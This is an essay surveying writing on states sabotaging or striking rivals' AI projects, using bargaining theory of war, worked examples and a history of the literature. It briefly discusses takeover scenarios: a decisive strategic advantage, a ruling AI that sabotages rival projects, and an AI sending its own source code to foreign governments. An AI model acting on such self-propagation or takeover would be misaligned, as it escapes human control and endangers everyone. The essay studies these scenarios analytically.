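# Preventive attack and sabotage in models of the AI race

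## What it means to attack a rival's AI project

An AI race is a competition to be first to build an AI system much more capable than any that exists today. The competitors are companies and, on most recent accounts, states. Writing about the race has mostly dealt with speed, and with how much safety work each competitor gives up to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model assumes that this AI will transform the world, so each team has a reason to finish first even if it must skimp on safety. The teams in this model cannot interfere with each other. A smaller literature, mostly written since 2024, considers how a state that expects to lose might damage the leader's project with cyberattacks or missiles before the leader finishes.

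### Who is racing

The most capable AI systems come from a few companies, called frontier laboratories. Several American ones openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be more capable still, far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous races, one among roughly five companies and one between the United States and China.

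Governments haven't yet pushed the companies aside, though some analysts expected them to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* quotes Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, predicting that governments would probably out-resource any private company once they took superhuman AI seriously. In the United States, companies still seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build such systems, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

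Patell and Guest also explain why a foreign government might treat a company's project as a state's project. The US government buys AI for military use, with recent awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that had a ceiling of $200 million, and its ties to the companies could become closer. Foreign officials might also assume that the ties are already close. After AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research they cite. This assumption probably matters more for preventive attack than any contract, because a government decides whether to attack based on what it believes about a project, and a laboratory's independence protects it only if that government believes the laboratory is independent.

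American politics has given such beliefs some support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, together with President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the idea of a race between states may still rest partly on what one side says about the other.

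### Why a lead might grow

Falling six months behind could matter much more in AI than in most industries because AI progress may feed on itself. AI systems that can do AI research would help to build better AI systems, which would do the research better still. Rapid growth of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates it with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its owner could make 10,000 copies. The paper does not assume that all this extra labour turns into progress, but even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A rival that started the same process six months after the leader would then begin five years behind, measured at the old pace of progress.

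Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that a state slightly behind in drones or other automated weapons can still deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. A state many generations of technology behind may have no such fallback, and they thought a gap that large was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar claim to a wider audience, calling it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

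How much of this a reader accepts depends mostly on how fast they expect the loop to run. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive lead, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

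### Decisive strategic advantage

The reading group was discussing a chapter of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. When writers apply the term to states, it means a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest also require that the holder can sustain the position indefinitely.

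Other authors use different terms for it. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, prefer "decisive military advantage" and identify two conditions that would have to hold for superintelligence to provide one. First, military capability would have to jump so abruptly that other states could not keep up by running their own AI projects. Second, the new capability would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or by stopping its missiles in flight.

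Researchers disagree about whether any of this is possible. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear", because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

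This doubt does not remove the danger of attack. A government that merely fears a rival's decisive advantage has the same motive to attack as one that correctly foresees it. Patell and Guest base their whole analysis on the idea that the risk of extreme preventive action may rise with the perceived threat, even if such an advantage is technically impossible.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

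Strategists distinguished pre-emptive from preventive attacks long before AI. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives the usual definitions. In a pre-emptive attack, a state believes its enemy is about to strike and prefers to strike first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. In a preventive attack, a state expects the balance of power to shift against it and prefers to fight sooner rather than later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. Theorists of war trace many preventive attacks to a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot bind itself not to use the power it will hold later.

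An attack on an unfinished AI project is preventive under these definitions because the attacker fears what the rival will be able to do once the system works. The argument also requires the attacker to act before then because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a superintelligence would not confer a decisive advantage if other states could still deter its owner. RAND treats prevention and pre-emption as two ends of a continuum, and an AI case could be closer to the pre-emptive end if a state believed that its rival was weeks from finishing and meant to disarm it immediately afterwards.

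Writers on AI use "preventive" and "preemptive" loosely. Katzke and Futerman call an attack on a superintelligence project "preemptive" because it comes before the superintelligence exists, which is close to the textbook description of prevention. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage" in their abstract and "preemptive attack" later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "preemption" to mean moving to build AGI before the other side does.

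The confusion is older than the AI debate. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 applied "preemption" to both kinds of attack. The distinction matters because international law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence but usually not a preventive one. Calling a strike on a data centre "pre-emptive" therefore makes it sound more lawful than it probably would be.

### The parts of an AI project

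Software can seem an odd thing to bomb. But a frontier AI system depends on a great deal of heavy equipment, and on people.

Developers train these systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and their factories depend on scarce machinery. Ferguson lists both the advanced chip plants and the lithography machines inside them among the constraints on the race. A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an important part of the American supply is made outside American territory and close to China.

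The chips sit in large data centres, which need electricity and cooling on an industrial scale and are easy to observe by satellite. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares clusters of data centres that train and run military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also identifies the electrical and water projects that serve these clusters as further places to apply pressure.

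Skilled staff are scarcer than the buildings. Ferguson puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, and describes the pool of electricians and other workers who can build the sites as larger but still limited.

An AI project produces a set of model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training and that determine what it can do. Because weights are data, a rival can steal them by copying them. Theft lets the rival catch up but, unlike damage, doesn't set the owner back, since the owner still has the original.

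Targets also differ in how soon an attack on them would take effect. Destroying a chip factory would delay data centres planned for later years, but it might barely affect a project close to completion. Damaging the data centre where training is under way, or its power supply, would interrupt the work at once. A state therefore has fewer useful targets if it is late to discover how far ahead its rival is.

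### Sabotage and kinetic strikes

Attacks on a rival's AI project fall into two broad groups, sabotage and kinetic strikes. Sabotage is covert or overt damage short of open war, done chiefly through cyberattacks or with the help of insiders. Writers on AI most readily cite the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. A kinetic strike is an attack with physical weapons, such as a missile fired at a data centre.

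Sabotage is attractive because the victim may not know who did it, or even that anyone did. The same secrecy may also keep the attacker from learning how much damage it has done or how soon the project will recover. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a determined programme.

A missile strike leaves less doubt on both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues say nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles, although they expect sabotage to make such strikes unnecessary. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a strike on either one's soil could start a war between them. Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker might gamble on keeping the war limited. They add that having cyber and conventional weapons available could make an attack more likely, because these weapons look less likely to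 provoke full retaliation.

### What changes when a rival can use force

In a commercial race, the most a company can lose to a rival is the market and its investors' money. Rivals don't destroy its computers because it is ahead. Each company therefore weighs the danger of moving too fast against the danger of coming second, and a bigger lead always helps.

If a follower can stop the leader by force, being ahead carries a risk. The closer the leader comes to finishing, the stronger the follower's reason to attack and the less time the follower has left to do so. The leader might slow down to look less threatening, spend money on hiding its project and hardening it against attack, or move as quickly as possible through the period in which it is vulnerable. It might also carry on as before if it thinks the threat is a bluff. A private laboratory could lose its data centres because of a quarrel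 between governments that it does not control.

The analysis of this problem developed in the following steps:

- 2009: Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compares intelligent software with nuclear weapons as a problem for arms control.
- 2011: Shulman and Armstrong describe how a lead of months could let one state disarm the others.
- 2013: Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which teams trade safety for speed.
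- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines decisive strategic advantage.
- December 2024: Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence invites attack and so defeats its own purpose.
- March 2025: Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable them.
- September 2025: Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) takes up whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all.
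- December 2025: *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an AGI race in which no threat of retaliation restrains the leader.
- February 2026: Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals that might otherwise attack.
- June 2026: *AI Sovereignty* treats data centres with military uses as plausible targets.
- October 2026: Rendall and colleagues name war as one of three dangers of racing, with defeat and loss of control over AI as the others.

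## 1995 to 2006: why a state attacks a rival that is growing stronger

The theory that explains preventive attack comes mainly from two articles in *International Organization*. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when they know war will harm them. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that several of Fearon's answers were versions of the same answer. Both treat war as a failure of bargaining between governments that competently weigh the harms and benefits. Fearon doesn't claim that real governments always do so, but he thinks we can't judge how much irrationality contributes to war until we know what rational governments would do.

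### War as a bargaining failure

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player ($50 on average, minus $20). Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war, so many deals are possible.

In general, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost A and B cA and cB, measured as fractions of the prize. A prefers a deal to war if its share is above p − cA, and B prefers a deal if A's share is below p + cB. The gap between these two points is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

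A state can expect to gain from a war and still gain more from a settlement, which weakens the common explanation that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. A rival's growth does not explain war by itself either. The rising state wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to keep the peace.

States might fight because some prizes cannot be divided, and first place in an AI race may look like one of them. Fearon thought such cases were rare, because states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. Powell objected that even if a prize is indivisible, two states could award it by a lottery with the same odds as the war, and both would save the cost of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell compared this with arbitration, which spares two companies the expense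 of a trial only if the ruling binds them.

### Private information

Fearon's first explanation for missed deals is that governments know things about themselves that their rivals don't. If both players in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies both. They could clear up the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to lie.

Suppose A is deciding how much to demand and does not know how willing B is to fight. A larger demand brings A more if B gives way, but it raises the risk of war. B could announce what it would fight for, but a timid B would make the same announcement as a resolute one, because both want A to demand less. A therefore learns nothing from it. B can make itself believed by doing something that a timid state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but this also creates a risk of war. In July 1914 Russia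 warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German government had expected bluster and discounted the warning.

Fearon's other main case, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, resembles cyber sabotage more closely. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, partly because Japanese intelligence had a much better picture of Russian weaknesses. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate without spoiling its plan of attack. A state that has found a way to disable a rival's data centres has a similar problem, because proving that the threat is real would help the rival fix the weakness.

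Powell accepts that private information matters but thinks it explains some wars badly. After several years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength, yet civil wars can go on for decades. He also points to the 1930s, when the British government was at first unsure what Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became more willing to fight, because it concluded that he wanted more than it would concede. In the standard models of private information, better knowledge should have led to a deal.

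*War Is in the Error Term* objects instead that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this account, explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Such a theory can identify dangerous situations but should not be expected to predict a particular attack.

### The commitment problem

Fearon's second explanation applies even when both states are fully informed. A declining state could fight today at good odds, but its rival will soon be much stronger. To prevent an attack, the rising state has to offer at least as much as the declining state could expect from war. If handing over everything in dispute today would not be enough, it must also promise more later. But by then it will be strong enough to break the promise, and no court can enforce it. The declining state foresees this and attacks while its odds are still good.

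Neither government has to be aggressive or mistaken for this to happen. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival has grown stronger, rather than a later attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. An Iraq that controlled much of the world's oil could have won large concessions from the United States without fighting, though nobody expected it to invade. In an AI race, then, a rival's sincere assurance that it has no plans for conquest would not remove the motive to attack.

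Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914 had the same structure. Russia might have liked to promise that, once stronger, it would not press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though it was not the only cause of the First World War.

Powell turned this reasoning into a general condition. The surplus that peace would save is everything there is to divide, minus the sum of what each side could secure for itself by fighting today. If the amount the rising state could secure by fighting is about to grow by more than this surplus within a single period, with the future amount discounted to today, no credible offer can prevent war.

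His condition also covers pre-emptive war. Where striking first gives a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating shifts power to its enemy by letting it strike first. Concessions can also shift power when the thing conceded is a source of strength, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Small concessions of this kind need not lead to war, because each changes the balance only slightly, but a single concession that changes it sharply can. In a dispute about AI, access to advanced chips could be such a concession, since the chips help to build the system in dispute.

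Powell adds a separate reason for attack, the expense of deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that keeping enough forces to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state in this position may be able to deter its rival every year and still conclude that one war would cost less.

### When does an attack pay?

The standard model puts numbers on this choice. The two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war with probability p today and with a lower probability, q, after the shift. War costs it c in every period from then on. The discount factor δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. The declining state attacks if

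(p − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(q − c)/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of war. A winner keeps the prize forever, so this value is the state's chance of winning minus the cost, all multiplied by the value of an endless stream of periods. The right side is the most that peace can offer, which is the whole prize today and a share of q − c in each later period, or zero if q − c is negative. The later share is only q − c because, in Fearon's version, the rising state will demand everything it can get without provoking a war. Fearon counts the cost of war once rather than in each period, which changes the notation but not the logic.

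The following example is the author's own. Let δ be 0.9, so that a stream of 1 per period for ever is worth 10 today, of which 9 comes from later periods. Let the state's chance of winning a war be p = 0.5 now and q = 0.05 after the shift, and let c be 0.1. War now is worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4. Peace is worth only 1, because the state gets nothing after the shift, when its 5% chance of winning is too low for it to credibly threaten a war that costs 0.1. The state therefore attacks, since war is worth more to it than peace.

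An AI project may not succeed, however. Suppose the shift happens next period with probability π, and the odds otherwise stay at 0.5 permanently. Without the shift, the declining state keeps a share of 0.4, which is worth 3.6 over all later periods. Peace is then worth 1 + 3.6(1 − π), and war is worth more than peace once π exceeds about 17%. If c is 0.3, war is worth 2 and peace is worth 1 + 1.8(1 − π), which raises the threshold to about 44%. If c is 0.4, war is never better than peace, because it is worth no more than the prize the state could have today without fighting.

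The thresholds depend heavily on assumptions that the formula makes easy to overlook:

| Assumption | Chance of the shift above which war pays, c = 0.1 | The same, c = 0.3 | Cost at which war stops paying at any chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 17% | 44% | 0.4 |
| Rival concedes only half the prize today | 3% | 17% | 0.45 |
| Declining state sets the terms of later deals | 59% | never | 0.19 |
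| Domination is worth −1 a period, defeat today 0 | 5% | 7% | 1.3 |
| Domination and defeat today are both worth −1 a period | 22% | 44% | 0.8 |

The basic example makes peace easier by assuming that the rising state hands over everything it can today. A government that believed it was about to win the AI race might offer much less, and if it offered half the prize, a 3% chance of the shift would be enough for war. The third row uses Powell's version of the model, which makes war less likely. In it, the declining state makes the offers and gives its rival just enough to keep it from fighting. If war would do as much damage to the rival as to the declining state, the declining state keeps far more after the shift and has much less reason to attack.

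In the last two rows, the worst outcome is permanent domination by the rival, rather than a share of zero. A government might regard domination as much worse than losing a dispute, so the table gives it a value of −1 per period. If the state would lose only the prize by losing a war today, but could not hope to resist after the shift, even a small chance of domination justifies an attack. If defeat today would also bring domination, the threshold at low cost is slightly higher than in the basic example, because attacking risks the outcome the state most fears. In both cases, the state will accept a much higher cost of war than before.

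That last effect matters most between nuclear powers. The loss from a war that destroyed cities would be far greater than 0.4 on this scale, and in the basic example even certain defeat in the race would not justify it. An attack therefore makes sense only if the attacker gambles that the war will stay limited, as Katzke and Futerman suggest it might, or would rather risk ruin than be dominated.

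### Shifts that are uncertain or hidden

Fearon and Powell mostly assume that everyone sees the shift in power coming. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) instead gives a state some probability of acquiring a new weapon in each period, and its rival must decide whether to attack first. War is more likely if the expected shift is large, probable and lasting. Because the decision depends on expectations, a state may attack a project that would have failed, or leave alone one that is about to succeed.

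Bas and Coe think something like this happened with the Soviet atomic bomb. In 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about getting plenty of bombs and dropping "one on Stalin", yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, which tested a bomb three years later. Bas and Coe argue that the Americans held back partly because they expected the Soviets to take much longer. Other accounts give more importance to moral doubts or the weakness of American forces at the time, so the case supports their model, but not conclusively.

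Their model also allows for an attack before either side has the weapon, if one side is more likely to get it first. Because the advantage can pass back and forth, states may fear later wars as well as a bad peace, which makes them more willing to fight now. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears only a bad peace.

In Bas and Coe's model, neither state chooses whether to pursue the weapon. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. In their model, if a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace holds. If the investment may go undetected, the state is tempted to finish in secret and present the new balance of power as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

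A state can also slow a rival's rise with limited attacks, which Peter Schram studies in *Hassling* (2021). Such attacks can make a full preventive war unnecessary. In the basic example at c = 0.1, the threshold for war is a 17% chance of the shift. A state that saw a 30% chance would go to war, but a covert operation that cut the chance to 10% would make peace the better choice. Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their model, but they comment in a footnote that the choice between a limited attack and a full war would depend on which was more cost-effective, and that a limited attack might have to be repeated. Sabotage could therefore replace a war or become a recurring form of conflict, and we cannot determine which from the theory alone.

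### Why AI is a hard case

Earlier shifts in power were seldom as large as the one that believers in a decisive strategic advantage expect. If q is close to zero, the declining state could no longer threaten anything and would depend entirely on its rival's goodwill. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes escape attack by limiting or giving away part of its new strength, and proposals to reassure rivals about AI look for ways to do this. But Bas and Coe point out that compensating a rival for a very large shift could require transfers that threaten the survival of the state that makes them. If the leading project belongs to a company, the company's government would also have to agree to make the transfers.

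The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. In the example with c = 0.1, war breaks out if the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 5% in one period. If the same fall happens in nine equal steps, the rising state can offer enough to prevent war at every step. Its largest offer is 85% of the prize in the first period, and the offers shrink after that. A period in this model is the time it takes to strike a new deal, and governments negotiate over months or years. An intelligence explosion that took less time than a round of talks would therefore be a single step, even if it looked gradual to the engineers.

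The shift in power would also be hard to observe. A big AI project probably couldn't hide its data centres for long, so a wholly secret programme, the central concern for Debs and Monteiro, is a less pressing danger than it was with nuclear weapons. But an outsider can't photograph how capable the latest system has become or how much of the research it now does itself. Bas and Coe's account of the Soviet bomb fits AI better, because the Americans knew the programme existed but misjudged how close it was to success. A government watching a rival's AI project could also overestimate or underestimate its progress, and if it overestimated, it might attack a project that was years from changing the balance of power.

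## 2009 to 2019: the first writing on war over an intelligence explosion

The bargaining theory of war was in place by 2006, but the first writers on conflict over an intelligence explosion made little use of it. They started from arms control and asked whether governments could agree to slow AI down. They discussed force mainly as a way to enforce such an agreement, or as something the winner of the race might use afterwards. Few considered that a state might destroy a rival's unfinished project, and those who did wrote only a sentence or two about it.

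### Arms control for intelligent software

Shulman's 2009 paper addressed an existing dispute over whether regulation could slow AI research. Some writers wanted such regulation because an intelligence explosion might move too fast for people to deliberate or supervise. Their opponents replied that it would fail because countries compete with each other, and some cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman set out to identify how intelligent software differs from the nuclear case. His abstract mentions neither strikes nor sabotage, but the nuclear comparison suggests the possibility, since governments have used bombs as well as treaties against nuclear programmes. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay cites the paper on a narrower point, that better government surveillance would make it harder for private developers to stay hidden.

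Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong looked at how long a lead might last. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. These tests were three to eight years apart, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain formally took part. If an intelligence explosion took only months, a gap of that length would let the leader finish before anyone else began. The leader could then secure a military monopoly, and they thought this would cause far fewer deaths than preserving the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 would have.

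In this account, the winner of the race attacks after it ends. Shulman and Armstrong feared that outcome and mentioned permanent totalitarianism as one possible result.

They also explained why a treaty would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, but AI research, in their view, required only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can face sanctions afterwards, but a state that completes a covert intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

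Enforcement therefore has to work before the project succeeds, which leaves intrusive inspection or force. Shulman and Armstrong did not discuss an attack before that point. They suggested that if early AI gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers could use it to enforce safety rules and slow down the later steps, so the enforcers would again be states that had already won.

According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, McGinnis thought in 2010 that governments should not regulate AI at all. One of his reasons was that regulation would have to be global, and nations might race each other instead.

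### Bostrom on detecting and stopping a project

Bostrom's 2014 book argues that whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, other projects have time to copy the leader, and no project is likely to get far enough ahead. A project with a decisive advantage could suppress its competitors and form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

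Governments that saw it coming would have good reason to intervene before then. Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard, presumably because hardly anyone expected superintelligence soon. If respected scientists came to expect it, he thought the agencies would start to watch the relevant researchers, and governments would nationalise promising projects on their own territory. A powerful state might try to acquire a foreign project by theft, bribery, threats or conquest. If it could not, it might destroy the project, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent.

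This is the clearest early statement that a state might attack an unfinished AI project. Bostrom was predicting such an attack, not recommending it. His qualification about deterrence makes the likely victim a weak country that hosts an important project. Rendall and colleagues cite the same part of the book in 2026 but apply it to the harder case of two nuclear-armed states. They think one might risk war with the other if the other's AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

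Bostrom also considered how a government would find such a project. Watching a few well-funded projects would be fairly easy, but preventing all unauthorised work would require much wider surveillance. He thought AI research would be especially hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory could be done with pen and paper. The most capable researchers would be easier to find because they usually leave a visible trail.

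### The 1940s debate on preventive war

Bostrom asked whether a power with a decisive advantage would use it to take control of the world, and he took his main historical example from the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some Americans and Britons had wanted something close to that. The Dialogue Review magazine article *Superintelligent takeover* names the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, as a prominent advocate of preventive nuclear war, and says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, supported such a war "at times".

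Russell's position was more conditional than this suggests. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control nuclear technology and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected the other members to outvote it. Russell thought the offer generous. In a 1959 BBC interview, he said he had wanted great pressure put on the Soviet Union to accept it, and had thought war might be necessary if the Soviets kept refusing. He denied that he had simply advocated a nuclear war, but he had favoured an ultimatum and was prepared to see it carried out.

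The United States neither attacked nor issued such an ultimatum. *Superintelligence* treats the American position as a decisive strategic advantage that the country left unused because the moral, economic, political and human toll of a war of conquest was too high. Bas and Coe attribute some of the restraint to a bad forecast of when the Soviets would have a bomb. If the toll of war held the Americans back, an AI leader able to disarm its rivals without a heavy toll, as Shulman and Armstrong imagined, would have less reason for restraint. If the forecast held them back, the danger comes from a government that believes it knows how close its rival is.

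The Americans might not have been able to win. In the 2014 reading group run by KatjaGrace, one participant argued that the United States could have used its first few weapons on Soviet cities, quickly built more and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing a great deal of territory, most of its manufacturing and much of its army in 1941 and 1942. The bombers might not have got through, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third participant thought a government with equal chances of world dominance and destruction would refuse the gamble, though an AI indifferent to risk might accept it.

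The precedent fits the later AI debate only partly. In 1946 the country considering an attack was the stronger one, and it wanted to stop a follower from catching up. Writers on AI sabotage since 2024 mostly imagine a follower attacking the leader. Both attacks are preventive, because both attackers expect their position to get worse. But the follower would face a stronger opponent, and a successful attack would only delay someone else's monopoly, not give the follower its own.

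### Seizure, sabotage and policing

Several early writers expected states to use force against private developers rather than against each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay predicted that the US military would eventually confiscate an advanced AI project from a company such as Google or Goldman Sachs, unless the military was already secretly ahead. The essay argued that developers might escape to a country willing to shelter them, but that this probably wouldn't work for long because other states might act against such havens much as they act against terrorism. This scenario resembles Bostrom's attack on a poorly defended host, except that the attacker is a coalition.

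Paul Christiano made a similar point in a comment in the KatjaGrace reading group, replying to the suggestion that an AI company could take over the world by theft. He thought it much more likely that a company that dominated the economy would have its assets confiscated by force. Productivity alone would not protect it, because a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

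Another exchange in the same group comes closest to the later proposals for sabotage. One participant asked whether people would accept a friendly ruling AI that waged war on a secret project to build a dangerous one. A second, writing as Sebastian_Hagen, answered that the ruling AI would either sabotage the project or contain what it produced. It would not need to attack humans, since interfering with the hardware could achieve the same result, and he thought "sabotage" or "interdiction" described this better than "war". Hendrycks and colleagues later made a similar case for sabotage as a milder alternative to strikes. But Sebastian_Hagen's AI already rules the world and has nobody to fear, while a state that sabotages a rival has to consider how the rival will respond.

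The historian Michael Bess gave the policing role to an international body. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) excerpts a 2020 draft of his book. The draft lists a fictional scene set in 2109 in which collective security blocks a rogue government from creating an illicit superintelligence.

These texts differ on who would use force and against whom:

| Text | Who uses force | Against whom | When and why | The writer's attitude |
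|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | The winner of the race | Nuclear-armed rivals | After its intelligence explosion, to secure a monopoly | Fears it |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A powerful state | A foreign project it cannot acquire | Before takeoff is complete, to stop others from gaining control | Predicts it as a possibility |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | The military at home, other states abroad | Private developers and countries that shelter them | Once governments take AI seriously as a security threat | Predicts it |
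| Christiano, 2014 | Not specified | A company that dominates the economy | After the company has grown rich, to take its assets | Thinks it likelier than theft by the company |
| Sebastian_Hagen, 2014 | A ruling AI | A secret AI project | Before or after the dangerous AI is released, to contain it | Accepts it |
| Bess, 2020 | An international body | A rogue government | Before the government has a superintelligence | Presents it as a success |

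### International relations theory arrives

By the end of the decade, people were combining the study of war with the study of AI. Zwetsloot's (2018) reading list on AI and international security had headings for bargaining, for verification and enforcement, and for deterrence and assurance.

Maurizio Tinnirello's 2019 chapter, *Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System*, applied offensive realism, an established theory, to superintelligence. Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, start from the fact that no authority stands above states. Because a state can never be sure what its rivals intend, it tries to gain as much power as it can. Mearsheimer thought that no state could realistically dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the possibility that superintelligence would change this, and that a state with a decisive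 advantage could turn a world without a ruler into a hierarchy.

That possibility gives a follower more than one reason to consider an attack. In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack even a rival it believes is well-meaning. An offensive realist would add that no state can safely believe a rival is well-meaning. On either argument, an attack is still not sensible if it is unlikely to work or likely to bring nuclear retaliation.

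Alexey Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Patrick Green approached the subject from AI safety in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019). They sorted global solutions by whether none, one or many superintelligent AIs would exist. They considered it dangerous to use the first AI to take over the world. Rendall and colleagues cite this article and Katzke and Futerman's for the possibility that one state might strike another's data centres. Data centres are a far more definite target than the personal computer Bostrom had in mind five years earlier.

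### Why nobody modelled the attack

Shulman and Armstrong planned a game-theoretic model for the full version of their 2011 paper. The risk of catastrophe in that model depended on the number of competitors, the random variation in development times, how much speed a competitor gained by accepting more risk, and how strongly each competitor preferred safe AI. None of these factors describes one competitor's ability to stop another, which the 2013 race model also left out.

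The omission made sense given how people then pictured an AI project. If a small team could start an intelligence explosion on ordinary computers, a rival government might not know that the project existed. If the takeoff then lasted days, the government would have almost no time to act even if it found out. Destroying a particular building might not help either. One participant in the KatjaGrace group expected a "hardware overhang", meaning that the world would already have many times the hardware needed to run the right software by the time someone invented it. In 2016 Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, added that an AI might send its own source code to foreign governments, with instructions for building it.

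In the earlier numerical example, a state does better by going to war once the chance of the shift in power exceeds about 17%. Suppose it believes the chance is 30%, suspects ten equally likely sites and can disable only one. Even if the operation has no downside, the chance falls only to 27%. The state would have to disable five sites to get below the threshold, to 15%. If it knew where the project was, one successful operation would be enough.

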